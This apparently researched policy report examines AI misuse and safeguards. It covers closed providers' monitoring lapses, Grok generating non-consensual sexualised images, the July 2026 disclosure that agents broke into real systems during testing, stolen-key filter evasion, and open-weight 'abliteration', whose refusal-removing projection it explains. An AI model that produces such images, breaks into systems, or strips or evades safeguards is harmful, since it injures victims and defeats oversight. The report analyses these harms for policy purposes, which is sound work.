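To improve its models, Anthropic hires outside companies whose workers talk to Claude and rate the answers. Citing Anthropic's August risk report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on these conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The outside companies, not Anthropic, decided whom to admit, and many had no screening that would stop even a fairly unskilled attacker.

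The cause was a software setting, intended for internal use, that switched off the blocking and stopped the system from recording suspicious traffic or sending it to reviewers. Anthropic held the raw transcripts throughout, so it could have seen the use, but nothing prompted it to check them until eleven months had passed.

When it found the fault, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to provoke dangerous answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served good or bad ends.

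This is fairly reassuring about what happened, provided that Sonnet 5 did not miss much, since staff read only the transcripts it flagged. It is less reassuring about monitoring in general, because Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February while the filters were still off, did not consider these platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed then from very low to low, and says it now thinks other faults of the same kind are more likely to exist.

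An outsider's tip in April 2026 exposed another failure on the same platforms. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but this access had been possible for several weeks.

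Unreleased models also caused harm outside the companies that developed them. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had broken into real computer systems during testing, so withholding a model from release does not by itself contain it.

### Grok's images

The abuse of xAI's Grok was public, so finding it didn't require private logs. Grok is a chatbot that answers requests on the social network X, which belongs to the same group as xAI. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women with requests that Grok undress them or put them in a bikini, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total doesn't separate edits made without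 consent from other sexualised pictures, but even if only a small fraction were non-consensual, the number of victims would be large.

xAI could see the use, and by early January newspapers and governments had told it what was happening. It acted in steps. On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation in replies on X to paying subscribers, which left Grok's separate app open to others. About five days later X announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing.

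The restrictions did not work well. Nine Reuters journalists then asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and colleagues, often saying that the person had not agreed or would be humiliated. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or similar requests, so blocking such images was technically possible, and xAI had either chosen not to do it or done it badly.

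Regulators moved quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings against X to examine whether it had assessed the risks of Grok's features before introducing them in Europe.

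At first, closed release probably made this abuse worse than a downloadable model would have. People had been able to make such images with open-weight models for years, but they needed some skill or a specialised website. xAI supplied the computing power, removed the need for skill and published the results where victims' acquaintances could see them. But xAI could also change the service for everyone within days, which no developer can do with downloaded weights, and governments knew which company to pursue.

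### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated tools and investigators identified a ChatGPT account because of its violent content, and the company banned it. On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old user killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had known of the case and that some had wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI decided not to because it saw no credible and imminent plan to harm others. It contacted the police after the attack.

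The ban also failed to keep the attacker off the service. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI found a second account that its systems for catching returning users had missed. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for contacting the police, so that a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. It said it would have reported the first account under the new criteria.

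It is hard to know whether a report from OpenAI would have prevented the killings. The police had already visited the family's home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once removed firearms, which they later returned. A report would have given them new information about someone they already knew, and might have led them to act differently.

Reporting everybody who writes about violence would lead the police to investigate many harmless people. Suppose a provider flags 10,000 accounts a year, and five of their users would attack someone. If it reports them all, the police investigate 9,995 people who would have hurt nobody, including novelists and teenagers in distress. Reporting only the 100 most alarming accounts would let the police take each one seriously, but would probably miss some of the five. OpenAI's old criteria may have been too strict, but any criteria that caught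 all five would also subject many harmless people to investigation.

Several American states now allege much wider failures by OpenAI. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, an article by the news site Tech Policy Press, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and says it wants to work with the states. The allegations, which remain unproven, concern harm to the chatbot's own users as well as to third parties, so banning the user would often be the wrong remedy even if OpenAI recognised the danger in time.

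### Stolen keys and false names

Account bans are hard to enforce against people who use someone else's account, as a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 did. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, and in July 2024 it discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate images that broke its rules. According to the lawsuit Microsoft filed that December, the group collected exposed keys, wrote software that evaded the service's filters, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful images. The results included sexual images of celebrities.

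Microsoft could see these requests, but they were made with stolen keys and appeared to come from paying customers. Closing those customers' accounts would have punished the victims, so Microsoft cancelled the keys, added safeguards and went to court. A judge allowed it to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the people it accused, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

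The lawsuit probably damaged that group, whose members began to blame one another online. Even so, the attackers in Anthropic's September 2026 report were still using stolen keys, one of them for a month. A court case against named people can disrupt a group in ways a ban can't, but it takes months, and defendants abroad may never appear.

Companies that wanted to copy Claude used false identities on a larger scale. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, which also shuts out lawful users there. According to a report Anthropic published in February 2026, three Chinese developers linked to 24,000 fraudulent accounts bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 at once. The resellers mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers, and when Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

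These accounts were hard to spot individually because they averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each (16 million across 24,000 accounts), which a busy programmer could easily generate. Anthropic found the operations by comparing accounts, using shared payment methods, matching timing, internet addresses and information from other companies. This would have been much harder if it had discarded the traffic.

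Anthropic recognised the copying and caught one of the three companies, MiniMax, while it was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But by the time of publication, the three companies had obtained the 16 million exchanges, and banning them could not recover the data. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in portraying them as thieves. A criminal could use the same resellers to regain access after a ban, although copying a model is a different sort of harm from hacking a hospital.

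### What better monitoring would cost

Almost everyone whose conversations a provider stores has done nothing wrong. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and companies give them unpublished financial accounts and source code. Rules about who may read these logs help, but thieves can still steal them and courts can demand them. In May 2025, an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. The order did not affect businesses with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

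Monitoring also flags innocent users by mistake, and because abuse is so rare, even an accurate monitor does this often. If 100 of a million users are abusers, a monitor that flags 99% of abusers and 1% of everyone else will flag 99 abusers and 9,999 innocent people, so about 99 of every 100 alerts are wrong. A human reviewer can clear most of the innocent users, but only by reading their private conversations. If nobody reviews the alerts, some innocent users lose a service they depend on for work.

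Technical protections may ease the conflict between privacy and safety. Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, describes several in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. They include confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of a chip, and remote attestation, which lets an outsider check which program is running there. A customer could then verify that only an approved monitor reads its data, instead of trusting a promise. Tetali acknowledges difficulties with appeals, incidents and software updates. For example, a customer that has approved one version of a monitor has to decide whether to trust the next.

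Many of these cases became known partly through records the provider had kept. Anthropic could review eleven months of contractor conversations because it still had the transcripts. OpenAI could tell the police about an account it had banned eight months before the shooting, and Microsoft could trace the requests the thieves had made. Under older zero data retention contracts, an attack that no filter flagged leaves the provider nothing to examine later, as is also true of privately run open-weight models. The lack of well-known scandals under those contracts is therefore weak evidence that little abuse took place.

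## What happens to open-weight models after release

The developer of an open-weight model can set conditions in a licence, but after release others hold most of the remaining control. Hosting sites can remove copies, companies that run the model for customers can close accounts, and courts can punish users for the harm they do. Like a closed provider's controls, these measures work only if somebody notices the misuse and the abuser cannot switch to another copy.

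### Removing a model's refusals

A modified derivative is a copy of an open-weight model that someone has altered, here usually so that it refuses less. One popular way to make one, abliteration, needs no further training. Andrew Arditi and colleagues published the discovery behind it in 2024, as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, recounts. At each stage of its calculations, a language model represents a request as a long list of numbers, called activations. Arditi and colleagues gave models harmful and harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, r, that largely determines whether the model refuses. If r is scaled to length 1, subtracting it from the activations x gives

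x − (r · x) r.

If a model had only two activations, (3, 4), and its refusal direction were (1, 0), subtracting the part of the activations that lies along that direction would leave (0, 4). Everything else stays the same, so the model keeps most of its ability but rarely refuses. An uploader can build the subtraction into the weights, and people can then download and use the altered copy without knowing how it works. A free program called Heretic automates the process.

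Tse and colleagues point out that a single modification can reach many users. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals, and *Beyond the Binary* warns that standard tests often miss the change.

### Counting the derivatives

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic, according to Stokel-Walker. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that the site held over 2.9 million models that month, so about one in 450 carried such a tag. The count relies on tags chosen by uploaders, so it misses untagged derivatives, including those whose makers weakened the safeguards by accident. It probably also counts some models several times, because uploaders often publish the same model in several compressed sizes.

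*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted a different kind of derivative, image models fine-tuned to depict a particular real person. The usual technique trains a small add-on file, called a LoRA adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. It takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

Hawkins and colleagues first collected every model on the sharing site Civitai whose uploader had tagged it "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such models, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Uploaders used the tag loosely, as one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

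They then checked a smaller sample by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for versions of two popular families of open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and dropped those that hardly anyone used. They read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 to see which ones their makers intended for pictures of real people:

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion versions examined | 3,872 | 7,119 |
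| Intended to depict a real person | 11 (0.3%) | 799 (11%) |
| Flux versions examined | 1,286 | 3,072 |
| Intended to depict a real person | 186 (14%) | 1,085 (35%) |

The percentages for the two sites aren't quite comparable, because the Civitai sample contained only adapters. About 96% of the deepfake models depicted women, and none of the descriptions suggested that the person had consented.

The difference between the sites did not last. Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors, and users moved many of them to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in July 2025 that Hugging Face had more than 5,000 models that had been on Civitai. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had found on Civitai half a year earlier, so the ban may have reduced the public supply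 considerably, though other sites and private groups could have the rest.

### Why these counts don't measure harm

Models cause harm only when people use them, and upload and download counts don't show how people use them. Suppose 10,000 curious people download an adapter for a film star, adding 10,000 to the download count, and delete it within a day. The count would not change if a teenager trained an adapter on a classmate, shared it with nobody, and sent 50 fake nude pictures around the school.

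People also download uncensored models for fiction or research, and some download malware without knowing it. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a security researcher found five models carrying a program that gives an attacker control of the user's computer. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. The largest campaign advertised its two models as "uncensored", so at least some of the people who downloaded them were potential victims of an attack.

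Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, and they doubt that anyone can count the intimate images people make with these models, because so many are made on private computers. Explicit tags are also a poor measure of this use, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. Only 77 of the 34,439 celebrity models had the tag "nude", though nearly 5,000 had the tag "sexy".

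The better evidence of harm comes from the images investigators find. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. For that crime, the harm from open weights is serious. There is no comparable evidence for hacking, where an attack rarely reveals which model the attacker used.

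### Hosting sites as enforcers

A hosting site can remove a model from public view, but it cannot delete the copies people have already made. Hugging Face's rules, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, prohibit content that is designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can also remove models that fall outside its listed categories case by case, though ConductAtlas observes that the policy sets no criteria or notice period for this.

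In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that the user Audnai had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found another abliterated GLM-5.3 from Audnai still on the site in November, which Audnai claimed refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another uploader, dealignai, offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said it had produced working ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

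If Hugging Face was judging models by their labels, it did so inconsistently, since dealignai's description was as blunt as the one on the model Hugging Face removed. Labels are also a poor basis for a rule because uploaders can change them in a minute, and the two GLM-5.3 models from Audnai may have differed in little besides their labels. Judging models by what they can do is difficult too. The original GLM-5.3, published by Z.ai, can also build exploits, so a rule against every model capable of hacking would require Hugging Face to remove it, along with many ordinary coding models.

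Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, argues that abliteration merely "turns a model into an answering machine". 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, reports his claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that unrestricted models help professionals who investigate flaws. But he says they also attract criminals, and he distinguishes a criminal who strips a model on their own from a site that offers stripped models to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits are too small to justify the risk. Arditi is torn, and would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly all their limits.

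Weidmann is right that abliteration adds no knowledge. It may not help much with building exploits either, since CAISI found that the unmodified GLM-5.2 refused none of ten such tasks. It matters more for openly malicious requests, which GLM-5.2 mostly refused. Even then, a ready-made derivative only saves an attacker the trouble of making one. Vonk put the cost of doing so at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, which an organised gang could easily afford. A novice would gain more from a ready-made derivative, but few novices have the hardware to run a model of that size. The case for removing derivatives is therefore stronger for small models, particularly image models that run on a home computer, than for the very large models that attract most of the attention.

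Hosting sites enforce their rules better when they can recognise a violation without judging anyone's purpose. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai designed to produce photorealistic pictures of minors. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material and was removing five to ten a month. Hugging Face disabled the five models that carried the Windows program, but one of them was still available from Ollama, another source of open models. The researcher who found the five had scanned all 3.27 million public models on Hugging Face, so checking every model is feasible if the checker knows what to look for.

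Much of Hugging Face's enforcement depends on complaints. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a button for flagging content and a tag that warns of violent or sexual material. In July 2025, a spokeswoman told Transformer, for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that the company was always working to identify prohibited content, and asked people to report any they knew of. She did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company also searched for it proactively. Relying on complaints works badly for deepfakes because the person depicted usually does not know the model exists.

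A small number of users uploaded many of the celebrity models on Civitai, so banning people may achieve more than deleting files. One user had uploaded 975 models, almost 3% of the total. But about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model each, and banning repeat offenders can't stop them.

### Companies that run open models for others

Many people use open-weight models through a hosted inference provider instead of downloading them. The provider could monitor requests just as the provider of a closed model does. It can also filter requests, close accounts and refuse to run abliterated copies (those modified to remove refusals). But a banned customer can often buy access to the same model from a competitor the same day, so a ban by one host is less effective than a ban from a closed model that nobody else sells.

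Some hosts also store few records of how their models are used. In 2025, for example, Fireworks AI had a policy of not storing prompts or outputs for open models unless the customer agreed. Such a host struggles to connect separate conversations, just as a closed provider with zero data retention does. A host's published rules and storage policy don't show how much abuse it catches, and measuring that would take the same tests as for a closed provider.

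Hugging Face is a host of this kind. Its Spaces are small web applications that users publish and anybody can try in a browser, often free and on Hugging Face's hardware. In June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin's organisation, AI Forensics, collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had GLM-5.2 read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% contained a check on the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The review covered only the Spaces' code, so it would miss any refusals built into the models. Bouchaud therefore gave nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to make the person topless, and seven complied.

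To learn what people ask for, AI Forensics published its own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model classified 73% of them as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise a person in an uploaded picture (about 650 requests, or 60% of the total), and 6.7% (about 50) targeted a minor.

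This is much better evidence of intended misuse than a download count, because it records what users tried to do. It does not show how many people were involved, since AI Forensics stored nothing that could identify them. Someone who got an error may also have reworded the request and tried again, and both attempts would be counted. Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. That is doubtful, because repeated attempts could have raised the figure, and people refused by mainstream services may be especially likely to try an unknown one. It is also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. But even if the true share were half as large, a host that looked at its traffic would find the problem within a day.

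Officials reacted quickly. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French media regulator and the police service for illegal online content. In a letter of 30 July published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, a senator asked the company what review it carried out before such tools became public. Hugging Face has much more control over these Spaces than over downloaded models, because it supplies their computing power and can switch them off. A user who wants to continue then has to find another host or suitable hardware.

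### Servers open to strangers

People who run a model on their own equipment sometimes let the whole internet use it by mistake. In January 2026, the security researchers SentinelLABS and Censys reported that 293 days of internet scans had found about 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for running open models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the same computer, so the owner of each server, or someone who set it up for them, had changed that setting.

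Strangers who find such a server can use its model at the owner's expense, usually without an account or any monitoring. If they use it to write fraudulent messages, the traffic leads back to the owner. Nearly half of the servers also allowed the model to call other software, so an intruder could try to exploit that software as well as generate text.

The survey measured how many servers were exposed on the internet, not how many were abused. It counted internet addresses over many months, and a home connection can change its address several times, so there were probably far fewer than 175,000 machines at any one time. The researchers could read the standing instructions given to about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those instructions could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models they observed, though the instructions they couldn't read may have been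 harmful more or less often. The scans could not detect servers behind a firewall, where a careful criminal would put one.

### Licences and click-through gates

Most developers of open-weight models set conditions on how the models are used. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that American courts would enforce many of these conditions. A licence permits what a copyright owner could otherwise forbid. Copyright protects creative expression, but weights are numbers that an automated process produces, and they work more like a procedure than a text. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, there may be nothing to license.

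A developer could argue instead that the user agreed to a contract. Some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law allows people to copy. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so it may not bind someone who gets the model from a friend. Henderson and Lemley expect laws against hacking and breaking digital locks to offer developers little more.

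When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no developer had gone to court to seek damages or an injunction for a breach of its terms, though developers had suspended some accounts. Stable Diffusion's licence prohibits using the model to harass people, yet many people had openly used it to make sexual images of others without consent. Henderson and Lemley don't think cost explains the lack of lawsuits, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world and lawyers might take such cases for free.

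*Beyond the Binary* cites the case of Meta's Llama models. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Meta said any such use was unauthorised. This is weaker evidence about licences than the Stable Diffusion case, because even a licence with no loopholes would be hard to enforce against a foreign army, whereas many of the people and websites misusing Stable Diffusion were within reach of courts that could have heard a claim.

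A company with lawyers, customers and a reputation to protect may obey a licence that might be unenforceable to avoid a dispute, and so may a university. Henderson and Lemley do not regret that such terms may be unenforceable, partly because broad restrictions can discourage honest research and protect developers from competition. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid.

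California's AI Transparency Act combines the two approaches. It requires large providers to put hidden labels in AI-generated content and to make anyone who licenses their system keep the labels working. A provider that learns that a licensee has disabled the labels must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the act then requires the licensee to stop using the system. This duty to stop doesn't rest on the licence alone, but it applies only once the provider has learned of the change and revoked the licence. Tse and colleagues note that people who run open weights locally can remove such labels.

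Some developers ask users to accept their terms before downloading a model. Users of version 1.5 of Apertus, a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, download it from Hugging Face through a gate that records their agreement to an acceptable-use policy (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). This record makes it harder for users to claim they didn't know the rules, and may strengthen a contract claim. The gate is a much weaker control than vetted access, because nobody checks who the users are or what they want the model for.

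The gate also applies only to the first download. Apertus carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people pass on copies, so a user can accept the policy and then republish the weights elsewhere without a gate. Audnai's abliterated GLM-5.3 also has a gate, and anyone who accepts the uploader's conditions can download the files.

More practically, the Apertus gate lets the model's developers contact the people who downloaded it about updates. The developers can't make anyone install an update, but a hospital or software company that wants to fix a flaw will at least hear about it.

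### Punishing the user

Laws against fraud, hacking and abuse apply whichever model the offender used. Legislators have also written new laws against sexual deepfakes. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalize creating such images and then making them available to the public. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

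These laws can work without the developer's cooperation, but only after the harm has happened and only if the police can identify who did it. Businesses are easier to catch than individuals because they need customers, a web address and a way to take payment. In August 2024, for example, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that altered photographs to make people appear nude. Some of the sites used modified open models. By mid-2025, ten of the 16 were offline or unavailable in California.

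In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make intimate images without consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that the ban covers users as well as companies and was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, subject to formal adoption by the EU's member states. It could give hosting sites a much stronger reason to check what they run. For open image models, it will be hard for developers to say what counts as a reasonable safeguard when a user can remove it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models already acknowledges that open weights are difficult to monitor after release. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on their models.

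### What outsiders learn from the weights

Access to a model's weights lets people strip its safeguards, but it also lets researchers test how well those safeguards work. Arditi and colleagues could locate the refusal direction only because they could read and change the models' activations, which an ordinary API does not allow. Their discovery made abliteration possible, but it also showed that a safeguard developers relied on was much more fragile than it looked. O'Brien and colleagues needed the weights to test whether their filtered models could withstand retraining. Other researchers have tested "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The *International AI Safety Report* update says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Someone who believed developers' claims about unlearning might have published a dangerous model in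 the belief that it was safe.

Apertus shows what researchers can do when they also have the training data and copies of the model saved during training. Xu and colleagues describe an attempt to detect when the smaller Apertus model was making things up, using probes, simple programs that read a model's activations. Probes that worked on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B failed on Apertus. The researchers found that the activations grew about a hundredfold towards the model's later layers. After they corrected for this, a probe comparing a random invented statement with a random true one would rate the invented one as more suspicious 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The discovery led the developers to reconsider part of their training method.

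Other probes predicted when the model was about to get stuck repeating itself, before any repetition appeared in its output. A third study found that suppressing the model's internal representation of a widely spoken language worsened translation into a related smaller one, such as Galician or Afrikaans, while suppressing the smaller language had almost no effect on translation into the larger one. This suggests that the model relies on its representations of larger languages to handle smaller ones, and that collecting more text may not be enough to improve its performance in the smaller languages.

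Researchers could do some of the same work without a public download. A developer's own staff can study a closed model's activations, and the developer could let selected outsiders do so on its machines, as both Shevlane and Seger et al. proposed. But those outsiders would need the developer's permission, and a developer has little reason to invite people who want to show that its safeguards fail. With public weights, anyone can repeat an experiment and check the developer's claims.

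Much of this research used fairly small models. The Apertus model in the probe studies has 8 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as GLM-5.3, and the models in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments were slightly smaller. The benefits of these studies are therefore a good argument for publishing small models, which add little to what a skilled attacker can do, but a weaker argument for publishing the largest ones. Researchers do need large models to check whether results from small ones hold, and the most dangerous abilities may not exist in small models at all. But only a few research groups have the equipment to study a model of GLM-5.3's size, and a developer could give those groups the weights without publishing them.

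## What it costs to run an open-weight model

GLM-5.3 is free to download, but its weights take up about 750 gigabytes (GB), so an ordinary computer cannot run it. The serving cost is the cost of the hardware, energy and staff needed to run a trained model for users. For a large model, it depends mainly on how much memory the weights need and how busy the machine is.

### How much memory a model needs

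A graphics processor works fastest on data in its own memory, so anyone serving a large model normally loads all the weights there. The memory required is roughly

number of weights × bytes per weight + cache.

Each weight takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. The cache stores intermediate results for the text already processed, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, and each simultaneous conversation needs its own.

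Solaiman and colleagues calculated the cost of the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B at early 2025 prices. At 16 bits, the model's 405 billion weights take up 810 GB. Nvidia's H100 processor has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need eleven processors. An input of the maximum length, 128,000 tokens, adds 123 GB of cache. The total of 933 GB needs twelve processors, which cost about $300,000 at $25,000 each, not including the servers that house them. At 8 bits, the weights take up 405 GB, and eight processors costing $200,000 are enough.

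That cache takes up about one megabyte per token. Ten people using the maximum context length at once would need 1.2 terabytes (TB) for it, more than the model itself. Newer designs need much less. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 compresses its cache about tenfold, according to *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer.

Solaiman and colleagues suggest adding about 20% to the size of a model's weights for a quick estimate of the memory it needs. Mistral, the French developer, seems to use a similar allowance. Its retired Mistral Large 2 had 123 billion weights, which take up 246 GB at 16 bits each and about 62 GB at 4 bits. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* lists memory needs of 297 GB and 75 GB, about a fifth more in each case.

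The sum also shows a mistake in Solaiman and colleagues' figures for DeepSeek v3. The model has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 GB at 8 bits and 1.3 TB at 16. Solaiman and colleagues give its size as about 1.3 TB at 8 bits, so they appear to have doubled it by mistake. They recommend eight of Nvidia's H200 processors, which have 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. That is too little for 1.3 TB but enough for the correct size, so their recommendation is still sound, as is their estimate of $256,000 for the eight processors.

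### Three open-weight models of late 2026

The leading open-weight models have grown since then. The memory columns below cover the weights alone, without any cache:

| Model | Weights | Weights used per token | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 39 billion | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
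| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 billion | 49 billion | 2,100 GB | 1,050 GB | 525 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 billion | 104 billion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3 at 8 bits by default. vLLM's *GLM 5.3*, a guide from the makers of a popular free program for serving models, confirms that this version fits on one machine with eight H200s. That leaves about 375 GB of memory for the cache and other working data. For the model's full input length of a million tokens, the guide recommends eight of the newer B200s, which have 180 GB each. The 16-bit version needs several machines.

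Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion weights, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4*. At 8 bits per weight, it would barely fit on eight H200s, with less than 80 GB to spare. Mistral also offers a compressed version that runs on four B200s, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger, with 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with further training, so the hardware requirements for Kimi K3 should apply to both. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work with 4-bit weights, according to the model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page. At 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 TB, but the published file takes up 1.56 TB, partly because 4-bit formats also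 store scaling factors.

The simplest way to run Kimi K3 is on eight of Nvidia's B300s or eight of AMD's MI355Xs, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). vLLM's *Kimi K3* treats eight processors of this class as the minimum and recommends several machines for production traffic. Owners of older processors need more of them. The H200, for example, has far less memory than the B300 or MI355X, and the set-up in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* uses 32 H200s to run a single copy of the model. Those 32 would cost about $1 million at the early 2025 price.

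The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's processors, so some buyers who can afford them cannot get them. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own systems, which gives some of those buyers an alternative.

### Why use matters more than the purchase price

A machine costs nearly the same whether it is busy or idle, so the cost per token is the monthly cost divided by the number of tokens people actually generate. For a small user, the number of tokens matters much more than the monthly cost.

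Spread over three years, the $256,000 price of eight H200s comes to about $7,100 a month. If the machine draws 10 kilowatts and electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, power adds about $1,100 a month. Servers, cooling, repairs and staff cost extra. Renting avoids the upfront cost. In September 2026, the cloud company Vultr offered B200s from $3.50 an hour each, according to its *GLM 5.3*. At that price, renting eight for a 730-hour month costs $20,440.

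Suppose a research group has GLM-5.3 read 80 million tokens and write 20 million in a month. The hosted inference provider Featherless lists the model at $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output on its page *GLM 5.3*. Such prices are usually per million tokens, so the group would pay $112 for input and $88 for output, or $200 in total. Renting its own machine for the month would cost about a hundred times as much.

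Hosts can charge so little because they share each machine among many customers. To generate a token, the processors read the model's weights from memory, and they can use much of what they read for several requests at once. In *How to deploy Kimi K3 on Lambda*, the cloud company Lambda describes a test of Kimi K3 on sixteen B200 processors with 32 simultaneous requests. The processors generated about 9 tokens a second for each request, or 298 a second in total.

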